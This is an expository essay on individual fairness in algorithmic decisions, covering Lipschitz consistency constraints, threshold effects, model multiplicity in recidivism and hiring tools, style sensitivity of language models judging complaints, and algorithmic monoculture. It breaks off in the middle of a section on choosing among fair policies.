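# Individual fairness in learned decision policies: why similar people and agents get different outcomes, and how consistency constraints work

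## Learned policies and the rule that like cases be treated alike

Individual fairness requires a rule that makes decisions about people to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues brought it into computer science in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) as a condition on software that sorts people, such as a program that picks which credit card to show a website visitor.

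*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) gives the standard example of a breach. Two loan applicants have much the same credit history, job and salary, but the bank lends to only one of them. Something similar can happen to software agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, describe a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle. Both results can occur without anyone intending them. Often no person wrote the decision rule, and a computer fitted it to data or found it by trial and error.

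### Policies and how a computer learns them

A policy is a rule that takes the information on hand about a case and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls a policy deterministic if it maps each situation to a single action, and stochastic if it gives a probability distribution over actions. When there are only two actions, one probability per case is enough to describe the policy. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) write p(x) for the probability that a person with recorded characteristics x gets action 1. If action 1 is granting a loan, the probability of refusal is 1 − p(x). A deterministic policy is the special case in which p(x) is always 0 or 1.

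A policy can be learned from labelled records, such as a bank's files on past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that a learning algorithm looks for a function r that comes close to the labels. Least squares, for example, picks the r that minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the i-th borrower's file and yᵢ is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. With unlimited data, the best r(x) would be the share of people with characteristics x who repay. But a bank's data is limited, and the number of possible files grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so for most applicants the fitted value is an educated guess based on other people's records.

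*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which an agent observes its environment, its policy selects an action, and the environment responds. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Because no labels give the right action for each case, the learner has to try actions and observe the rewards, balancing actions that have produced high rewards so far against others that might produce higher ones.

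The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown payouts. In a contextual bandit, the learner gets some information before each choice. Lending fits this pattern fairly well. The bank sees an application, decides whether to lend, and then observes only the reward of the action it chose. If it refuses, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. In the general case, actions also change later situations, as when a treatment alters a patient's condition at the next visit.

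Several agents can also learn together. In the training that Wang and Xie describe, each robot or program receives its own reward, while the algorithm maximises the team's total. That total can be high even when the rewards are divided very unequally. Fairness research has been slow to address these settings. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of it concerned one-off classification, where a model labels each case only once.

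### Scores, decisions and chances

The function r in the bank's model is a risk score. The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold t and approving every applicant with r(x) above t. If lending to a defaulter costs the same as turning away a good borrower, the best threshold is 1/2. If defaults cost much more, the bank should set a higher threshold, which can change its decisions without changing the scores.

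A score of 0.7 is also less informative about one person than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of criminal risk, where a score of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even if a particular person among them never does. In lending, a score of 0.7 estimates what the borrower will do, so it differs from a 0.7 chance of approval, which describes the bank's behaviour.

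In an invented example with four applicants, one policy approves everyone who scores above 0.65. Under the other, the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.55 to 1 at a score of 0.75.

| Applicant | Score | Decision with threshold 0.65 | Chance of approval, graded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | approve | 1.00 |
| B | 0.66 | approve | 0.55 |
| C | 0.64 | refuse | 0.45 |
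| D | 0.30 | refuse | 0.00 |

B and C differ by 0.02 in score. The threshold policy turns that into the largest possible difference in outcome, while the graded policy turns it into a difference of 0.10. So a model can give similar people similar scores while the policy built on it gives them opposite decisions. Xue and colleagues motivate their work with a very similar case, in which a policy that only maximises reward may approve one applicant and reject another with a nearly identical financial profile because the two lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

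An audit of the scores alone would miss this, along with what the decision does to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes a hypothetical tool that wrongly rates Black inmates as high-risk more often than white inmates. If a high rating means more time in prison, the error harms them, but if it brings access to helpful services, the same error looks quite different. Some philosophers conclude that a score is neither fair nor unfair apart from its use.

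### Actions and outcomes

An action is what the policy does to someone, and an outcome is what happens to that person afterwards. A policy can treat two patients with identical charts equally by giving them the same drug, yet one may recover while the other does not.

Bandit models include this gap. In the model that Xue and colleagues use, the reward from an action is a predictable part, which depends on the person's characteristics and the action, plus random noise that averages zero. Two people with the same characteristics and the same action have the same expected reward, but the noise differs between them. No policy can therefore guarantee them equal results, even if the expected rewards are known exactly.

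Equal results can also require unequal treatment. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied two demographic groups under a policy that acts repeatedly over time. They traced gaps in long-run well-being to the policy's decisions, to disadvantages inherited from the past, and to the environment, which may reward one group less for the same action in the same situation. If the environment rewards the groups unequally, consistent decisions don't close the gap, and closing it takes a policy that compensates the disadvantaged group. If the environment rewards them equally, Deng and colleagues want as little differential treatment as possible, partly because it could widen the gap.

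We can measure fairness in both treatment and outcomes. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) defines treatment fairness as giving the treatment to the same percentage of each group, and outcome fairness as equal expected results among those who received it. If a hospital gives a drug to 30 of 100 patients in each of two groups, and 24 of those treated recover in one group but only 15 in the other, the hospital meets the first definition but not the second.

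Fairness in teams of software agents is usually judged by outcomes. In one of Wang and Xie's test environments, three predators chase a single prey, and each predator's reward at every step is the negative of its distance from the prey. When two hunt together and the third lags far behind, the third accumulates a large negative total. The run then counts as unfair because Wang and Xie measure how evenly the rewards are distributed, regardless of the choices that led to them.

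Dwork and colleagues use "outcome" for the category a classifier assigns to a person, which is an action in the sense used here. Individual fairness, as they define it, constrains what the policy does but does not guarantee anything about how people's lives go afterward.

### From equal cases to almost equal ones

The underlying principle is that equals should be treated equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces it to Aristotle's formula "treat like cases as like", under which two people who are equal in some relevant respect are owed equal treatment in that respect. Equal treatment can still mean different amounts, because Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone an identical share, from proportional equality, which gives each person a share in line with what they are due. If one worker puts in ten hours and another twenty, paying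 them £100 and £200 is numerically unequal but proportionally equal.

The rule that like cases be treated alike cannot be applied until someone specifies which features make cases alike. Dividing the same wages by hours worked, by need or by seniority would give different results, and each division would follow the rule under its own definition of likeness. The same problem arises in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Each side could cite the rule in support of its own statistical test, because the rule can mean either that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

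The maxim seems to have real content, though critics have long called it vacuous for this reason. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalized it and derived from it both Aristotle's proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. They worry that the maxim has too much content, because in their analysis it settles far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

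Equal treatment of equals constrains learned policies very little. It requires that if two applicants have identical files, x = x′, they get the same decision probabilities, p(x) = p(x′). Any policy that computes its probabilities from the file alone satisfies this automatically, unlike a loan officer, who might judge identical files differently when tired. The more detailed the files are, the fewer pairs of applicants match exactly, so the principle applies to fewer cases. A policy can approve everyone who earns £30,000 and reject someone who earns £29,999 without violating it, because the two cases are not equal. In the theory of fair division, the principle counts as a bare minimum because it places no limit on what happens to people who are almost the same.

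Individual fairness extends the rule that like cases be treated alike to learned policies, requiring them to treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues made this precise by limiting how much two people's outcome probabilities may differ, with a tighter limit when the distance between the two people is smaller.

The switch from actions to probabilities matters because a yes-or-no decision leaves little choice. For example, a bank might have 1,001 applicants with incomes from £20,000 to £30,000 in steps of £10. If applicants £10 apart must get the same answer, the second gets the same answer as the first, the third the same as the second, and so on, so the bank must approve all 1,001 or refuse them all. With probabilities, the chance of approval can rise by only 0.001 at each step and still go from 0 at the lowest income to 1 at the highest.

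Applicants with equal chances can still get different results. Suppose two neighbours in the middle of that line have chances of 0.500 and 0.501. If the bank makes a separate random draw for each, they get opposite decisions half the time. Xue and colleagues openly accept this and describe their requirement as ex ante, meaning that it holds before the draw. That may not console the applicant who loses the draw, and people who ask for consistency may not have a lottery in mind.

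Individual fairness also covers only half of the principle of comparative justice. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing* states that principle as treating similar cases similarly and dissimilar cases differently, and individual fairness requires only the first. A bank that refuses every applicant therefore satisfies it. Any reason to treat dissimilar cases differently has to come from elsewhere, normally from the decision-maker's own goals, such as a bank's interest in profit or a hospital's interest in its patients' recovery.

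### Individuals and groups

Individual fairness requires a policy to treat individuals similarly when they are similar for the task at hand, whatever groups they belong to. Group fairness, which is more widely known, requires some statistic, such as the approval rate or the rate of a certain kind of error, to be equal or nearly equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Its best-known form, statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group.

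*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes group constraints, which apply to averages, from individual constraints, which apply to specific pairs of people. A bank can approve exactly 40% of men and 40% of women and still approve one woman while rejecting another with a nearly identical file. The two kinds of constraint can also conflict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that if one group is much more likely to repay, a model that equalises results between groups may have to prefer individuals from one group over individuals from the other.

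*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* also describes an individual standard based on merit instead of similarity, under which a policy should never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. This standard depends on how people rank by qualification, whereas individual fairness in the sense of Dwork and colleagues depends on how similar they are.

A bank that wanted to be consistent in this sense would need to answer three questions. The first is where the disparities among similar applicants come from, since the bank presumably did not intend them. The second is what consistency should mean, including who counts as similar to whom and how much difference in treatment is too much. The third is how enforcing consistency affects the bank's results and its applicants.

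## Why near-identical cases are decided differently

Near-identical applicants usually get opposite decisions for ordinary reasons. Their scores may be almost the same but fall on either side of a threshold. A bank may have chosen one of many models that predict about equally well, when another would have ranked the two applicants in the opposite order. If a language model reads the applications, its answer can change with the wording of the file or from one run to the next. These causes also combine, since a small change in an applicant's score affects the decision only if the score is near a threshold.

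### Cut-offs

Suppose a lender earns £20 on a loan the borrower repays and loses £30 on a default. If an applicant repays with probability q, the lender makes 20q − 30(1 − q) pounds on average, or 50q − 30, which is zero at q = 0.60. The lender expects to gain 5 pence on an applicant at 0.601 and lose 5 pence on one at 0.599, so if it cares only about profit, it approves the first and refuses the second.

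Approving applicants with a probability between 0 and 1 would not increase this lender's expected profit. If it approves an applicant with probability p, its expected profit is p(50q − 30). This rises with p when q is even slightly above 0.60, so the best choice is p = 1, and falls with p when q is below 0.60, so the best choice is p = 0. The jump therefore comes from maximising profit, and would remain even if the scores were perfectly smooth and accurate. A lender can replace the jump with a gradual increase, as the Lipschitz condition requires, but only by giving up some profit.

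The lender has much less at stake than the applicants. Swapping its two decisions would cost it 10 pence on average, but one applicant would gain a loan and the other would lose one.

The lender doesn't know q and has to estimate it. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had files that closely match those of our two applicants, and 600 of them repaid. The standard error of that share (its typical sampling error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 0.015, which is nearly eight times the gap of 0.002 between the applicants. The lender would need records of 240,000 such borrowers to reduce the standard error to 0.001. With any realistic amount of data, the order in which the two applicants rank is close to random, and another year's records could easily reverse it.

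A lender with a fixed budget also has a cut-off, even if it never sets one. If it has money for 100 loans, it approves the 100 applicants with the highest scores and rejects the next one, who is almost identical to the last one approved. The decision on each applicant then also depends on who else applied. Trained teams of software agents face a similar all-or-nothing choice when a job needs only one of two identical robots.

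### Equally accurate models that disagree

The score itself depends on choices that have little to do with the applicant. Whoever builds the lender's model chooses which years of records to use, which columns, which settings and even which random number starts the training. Different choices often produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

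Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people or none. Suppose each makes a yes-or-no decision about the same 1,000 people and gets 100 wrong. They disagree about a person when only one of them is wrong, so they never disagree if they err on the same 100 people, and they disagree about 200 if their errors don't overlap. If the errors are independent, the models share about 10 of them and disagree about 180 people.

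Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extended this arithmetic to any number of models. Say there are K models, which on average get a share L of the cases wrong. Then μ = KL is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ. Pick two of the models and one person at random. The chance that the two models agree about that person is at least

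1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

If r of the K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of these disagreements is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, and the formula describes that worst case. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.80, which matches the 200 disagreements in 1,000.

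Singh and Castillo then measured the size of the problem in a real system, RisCanvi, which has helped prison staff in Catalonia since 2009 to judge whether an inmate will return to prison within five years of release. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built alternative scoring systems that add up small whole-number points for each risk factor. They kept 78 that came within about one percentage point of the best error rate and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, then tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019.

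Two models picked at random from the 78 agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Scoring systems of this type were wrong on about 35% of test cases, and for 78 models with that error rate the formula guarantees only about 54% agreement. For nearly 70% of the people, all 78 models gave the same prediction. Although the models differed a good deal in how many points they gave for each factor, most of their disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

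This frequent agreement is reassuring about arbitrariness but less so about accuracy, because the models made largely the same mistakes. For about 560 people, the prediction still depended on which model the prison service adopted. Singh and Castillo also studied only one prison system and one simple family of models. They required every risk factor to push the score in the expected direction, which ruled out many alternative models. They note that earlier work on standard datasets such as COMPAS often found much more disagreement.

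### Choosing between the models

An institution that knows its models give different results for the same person still has to make a decision. It could pick a model at random for each case, though people tend to dislike that. It could average the models' outputs or use the majority result, but then nobody can easily explain a score by pointing to one formula.

Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. If the prediction is yes or no, an inmate counts as a likely reoffender only if all 78 models predict it. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. An inmate usually can't see the scoring rule, let alone show that an equally good one would have given a lower score, so using the lowest score automatically gives the inmate the result of a successful appeal.

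The price is that the prison service misses more reoffenders.

| Result on the 2019 releases | Typical single scoring system | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated as reoffenders | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Among the 1,881 people, that means roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 75 more missed reoffenders. The current RisCanvi model misses 84% of reoffenders, so even the lenient rule is a large improvement on what Catalonia uses now. But accuracy improves partly because most released inmates do not reoffend, which favours any rule that leans towards low risk. The training records also overrepresented reoffenders, because for the releases of 2015 to 2018 they included only people who had already reoffended.

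The rule judges different people by different formulas, but the lowest of 78 scores is a fixed function of the file, so two inmates with identical files still get the same result. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which models are in the pool. Each model the researchers add can lower someone's score but never raise it, so the search for models becomes a policy decision about leniency.

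Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement between models. Their main method takes the two models that disagree most on a set of held-back records and finds the cases where one predicts clearly higher than the other. It uses the recorded outcomes to identify which model does worse on those cases, then shifts that model's predictions towards the outcomes and towards the average of all the models. The method keeps the change only if it passes a check on the held-back records, then moves on to the next pair. A second method finds the people most similar to a given person and corrects any model whose predictions for them are consistently too high or too low.

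Across several datasets, the pairwise method often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping the models' accuracy competitive. It cannot fix errors that all the models share, because it only acts where they disagree. A third method, which cleans the data first, looks more doubtful for decisions about people. It flips the training label of anyone whose outcome nearly all the good models got badly wrong. Some of those labels will be clerical errors, but others will correctly record borrowers who repaid when the models predicted they would not, and flipping those labels removes evidence that such borrowers can repay.

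None of these remedies addresses the cut-off. Even if every model scores one applicant 0.599 and the other 0.601, a lender whose cut-off falls between those scores will approve one and reject the other.

### When a person makes the final decision

Disagreement between models might not affect the outcome when a human makes the final decision, since a loan officer or judge can ignore a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in the 2022 admissions round of a selective American university. They used the same method to build two models that estimated each applicant's chance of admission, but trained one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, the first model ranked the admitted applicant higher 87% of the time and the second 88%.

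Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of the 19,545 applications. Each score came from one of two models, chosen at random for each application, and the officers did not know which. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, with the most disagreement in the middle of the range.

Among those applicants, the chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher of the two scores, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size (p = 0.21). The difference also did not grow steadily as the gap between the models widened, as it should have if the officers were relying on the score.

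Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but a smaller effect could still matter. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would raise their chances by a quarter. The university also used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score could advance or eliminate an applicant by itself. The officers may have given the score little weight overall, or they may have relied on it but discounted small differences. The experiment does not show which. When a score alone is enough to reject someone, no officer is involved who could discount small differences.

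### Measuring disagreement under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio to measure how unsettled a person's prediction is. It is the share of comparably good models that give the less common prediction for that person. If 60 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 140 would refuse, the conflict ratio is 0.30. It can never exceed 0.50. For a whole dataset, they use δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ.

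Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act already points this way. The Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 and an annex require the developer to document accuracy "for specific persons". Article 13 requires similar information for the organisation that uses the system, where appropriate. They conclude that developers could comply by supplying a tool that computes the conflict ratio for each new case.

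The legal argument is open to dispute. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a company could claim that accuracy figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that the Act does not define which persons it means, and that checking every individual case would go beyond what it currently requires of organisations that use these systems.

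There is also time to debate this, because most of the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been postponed. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The accuracy of the conflict ratio depends on the collection of models used to measure it. Frohnapfel and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which half the cases were toss-ups, so a perfect measurement would give those cases a conflict ratio of 0.50. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same records with different settings, and these missed much of the conflict. When they instead trained 200 trees, each on a fresh random resample of the records, the result was close to the right answer. They saw a similar pattern when they predicted employment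 from American survey data. A company that only retrains its model with a new random seed would therefore report too little disagreement.

Their own collections may err in the other direction, because they include any model within ten percentage points of the best one. The best accuracy on the survey data was about 78%, so a model with 68% qualified despite being far from equally good. Singh and Castillo allowed a gap of about one point. The looser the limit, the more the conflict ratio reflects the predictions of worse models, and any standard under the Act would have to specify the limit.

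### Language models

The models discussed so far compute a score from a table of facts. A language model processes the application as text, so two people can state the same facts and still give it different inputs.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how much writing style affects decisions on consumer complaints about American banks and lenders. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles and were told to keep every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, education and social status, from different types of place. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should get nothing, some non-monetary help or money. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, neither of which is close to today's strongest models. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of written text.

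Priest distinguishes profiling from arbitrariness. Profiling means that a style of writing associated with some group gets systematically better or worse results. Arbitrariness means that a decision changes for reasons that shouldn't matter, in no particular direction. An audit that compares average results between groups will find profiling but can miss arbitrariness completely.

There was some profiling, with complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people doing slightly better, but the rate of monetary awards never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Arbitrariness was easier to see. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and between 2.6% and 3.3% with Jev. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money to some of the 36 versions and not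 to others.

The two findings are compatible because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. If a plainer style wins money for one complainant and loses the same amount for another, the average doesn't change even though style affected both results.

GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. A lottery that awarded money at that rate, without reading anything, would treat two versions of a case differently about 16% of the time. The model did so 3.8% of the time, roughly a quarter as often. Changing the facts moved the systems' outcomes at least 49 times as much as the largest gap between styles.

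Priest registered the main tests for profiling in advance, but not the disagreement measure. When two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites, one found an important change of fact in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, but leaving out the suspect rewrites barely reduced the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may have been unrelated to style, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different one of the three remedies in 2.8% of cases when Priest later gave it identical texts a second time.

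One remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same neutral style before the system decides. For GPT-4o-mini, this shrank the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between status levels by 87%. For Jev, it reversed two of the gaps, so the styles that had done better now did worse. It did not make individual decisions detectably more stable in either system. Priest suggests that the standardising rewrite is itself a paraphrase, and the decision is as sensitive to its wording as to any other. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles helped only slightly, cutting disagreement about money from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Developers can also train a model directly to give similar answers to different wordings of the same case.

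Some systems give different scores to identical applications. For *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, the London campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical listings for a legal job on Talenteria, a recruitment platform, and sent the same CV to each. The scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. For a technical job, they ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. A second platform, Manatal, was more consistent and gave eight of ten identical applications for the technical job the same score.

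A spread of 1.73 points matters because employers can use scores to decide whom to reject or interview. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a second round in which the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6 and send anyone scoring from 6 to 9 to interview. Two of the identical legal candidates scored below 6 and should have gone to the rejection folder while others went through to interview. The software instead left those two unsorted, which Privacy International says may have been a technical fault. Because of the same fault or another one, it also rejected two technical candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

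Privacy International's test was small, using two real people's CVs on free trial accounts, and Talenteria has since moved to a newer OpenAI model. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability should be expected and that qualified human reviewers also sometimes weigh the same CV differently. That is a fair point, and Privacy International did not give the same CVs to human recruiters to see how much their assessments varied.

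If the variation comes from the language model's random sampling, identical candidates had identical chances, so the policy treated them the same before the draw. But the employer didn't choose to hold a lottery, and neither the employer nor the candidates knew one was taking place. The same isn't necessarily true of a complaint rewritten in another style, because the new wording may change its chances.

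### When an arbitrary decision is wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2022) that arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, except in special circumstances. A shopkeeper who turns down a job applicant for a silly reason is being foolish, but the applicant can try the shop next door, where that reason probably doesn't apply.

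When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the same quirk counts against the same person everywhere. That person loses access to a wide range of opportunities without good reason, and Creel and Hellman argue that this broad exclusion is the moral wrong.

A borderline applicant is more likely to be refused by every lender when the lenders all use the same model. Suppose an applicant near the cut-off has an even chance of approval from each of ten lenders, depending on chance details of how each lender's model was built. The probability that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024 if the models are independent, but 1 in 2 if all ten lenders buy the same model. Each lender approves the same share of borderline applicants either way, so an audit of any single lender would find no difference.

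The argument is weakest where people can't turn to another decision-maker, as when a prisoner seeks parole or a customer complains to a bank. One arbitrary refusal can then do as much harm as repeated refusals do in the job market. The argument also seems too hasty where the decision-maker owes people reasons, as a court or public office does. Priest similarly objects that an individual who loses a remedy suffers the same loss whether it results from a pattern against their group or from chance effects of wording.

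To apply the argument to a real market, one has to show that the same people are rejected everywhere and that the reason is a poor one. If ten lenders refuse someone who really would default, the refusals are repeated but not arbitrary.

### One vendor, 3.4 million applicants

Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many employers use the same or similar software to make decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one using data from pymetrics, a company that screened 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Creel is a co-author, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* presents the study as a test of the earlier theory.

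Applicants to these employers played short online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thinking. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in its own database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and on average 41.8% of applications fell below the standard cut-off of 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected, because an employer with 2,404 applications for a job has little time to look at those the software does not recommend.

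Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were rejected for all four, and among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If every job had a 41.8% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, the figures would have been about 3% and less than 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between jobs. Bommasani and colleagues used each job's actual rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

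The likely mechanism is that twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics stored the results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry that result into every application for almost eleven months. In rarer cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra rejections come from having a single vendor.

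I̶t̶ is a weaker comparison than it looks.

The economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so none had a trait that would put off every employer. Some real applicants, however, are weaker candidates for almost any job, and ten recruiters working separately would also tend to agree about them. These differences between applicants could explain part of the excess at pymetrics.

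A simulation addresses part of the worry. Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same games, the company could simulate how people would have fared in jobs they never applied for. It did so for 939 randomly chosen applicants and 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models, so where people applied mattered a great deal. Since nobody applies for every job, Bommasani and colleagues also limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

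Pooling the decisions also hid differences between racial groups. Under an American rule of thumb, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Pymetrics passed this test when all jobs were combined, with 52.5% of Black applicants above the cutoff compared with 58.3% of white applicants. When each job was tested separately, 10.6% of jobs failed for Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of those jobs.

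Bommasani and colleagues found that the same people were rejected repeatedly, more often than chance would explain, which supports half of Creel and Hellman's argument. The other half depends on how well the games predict job performance, which the researchers did not examine. There was a reason for many of the repeated rejections if the games predict it well, but if they predict it badly, a large number of people lost opportunities because of a few minutes of play.

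Individual fairness allows the same applicant to be rejected repeatedly by different employers, because it only compares two people under one policy. Every pymetrics model gave identical results to people with identical games, and that consistency allowed a rejection to repeat. Talenteria's erratic scores would have given an unlucky applicant another chance at the next employer. Remedies for model multiplicity can have the same effect as pymetrics's consistency. Reconciling the models inside one bank spares its customers an arbitrary result, but if ten banks reconciled their models with each other, a borderline applicant would get the same answer from all ten.

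## The Lipschitz condition: similar people get similar probabilities

To apply individual fairness, someone has to say how far a policy's treatment of two people may differ. Dwork and colleagues set the limit at the distance between them. Write M(x) for the policy's probabilities for person x, one for each possible action. Write d(x, y) for the distance between x and y for the task at hand, and D for a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The policy is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

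D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call a function that obeys this kind of limit Lipschitz, after Rudolf Lipschitz. Two loan applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance of approval, and the chances of two applicants at distance 0.02 may differ by at most two percentage points.

The distance can be almost any function that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. Dwork and colleagues expect someone other than the decision-maker, such as a regulator, to supply the distance and make it public.

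Later work often measures distance in ordinary units and uses a separate constant, L, to set how strict the condition is. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition becomes |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × distance, where p(x) is the chance of a yes. If a lender measures distance as the difference in repayment chance and L is 10, two applicants whose repayment chances differ by 0.01 can have approval chances that differ by at most 0.1.

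### Two measures of unequal treatment

The simplest choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all actions a.

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of three credit cards, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one visitor and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The probabilities differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.1. With only two actions, such as yes and no, the distance is the difference in the probability of a yes.

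Dwork and colleagues also consider a relative distance, which is the largest log-ratio between the two people's probabilities for any action:

D(P, Q) = max |ln(P(a)/Q(a))|, taken over all actions a.

The two measures differ most for rare actions. Suppose a bank closes one customer's account with probability 0.001 and another's with probability 0.02. The total variation distance is 0.019, slightly less than the 0.02 between approval probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. But the second customer is 20 times as likely to lose the account, so the log-ratio distance is about 3.0, compared with 0.04 for the approvals. The log-ratio therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences.

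The log-ratio distance works poorly where clear cases should get a certain answer. If one applicant has no chance of a loan, the log-ratio distance to anyone with a positive chance is infinite, so a lender that always refuses the weakest applicants would have to refuse everyone at a finite distance from them. Total variation allows a policy to refuse or approve people with certainty. But it never exceeds 1, so whoever sets the distances has to decide how different two people must be before the policy may treat them in opposite ways. The log-ratio distance has no upper limit, so the constraint loosens gradually as people become less alike. It is also stricter, because total variation is never larger than the log-ratio distance.

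### Choosing among the fair policies

Many policies satisfy the condition. A lender that approves 40% of applicants at random without reading their files always does, since every applicant has the same chance. So does a lender whose approval chance falls gradually as the chance of repayment rises, even though this favors applicants who are less likely to repay. Dwork and colleagues leave this freedom deliberately. A company that wants customers with good credit and one with a product for people with poor credit can both use the same distances.

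The decision-maker's own goals select the policy. Let loss(x, a) be what it costs the decision-maker to take action a for person x. The best fair policy solves this problem:

- minimise the average over all people x of Σ M(x)(a) × loss(x, a), summed over the actions a;
- keep D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y;
- keep each person's probabilities at zero or above, with a sum of 1.

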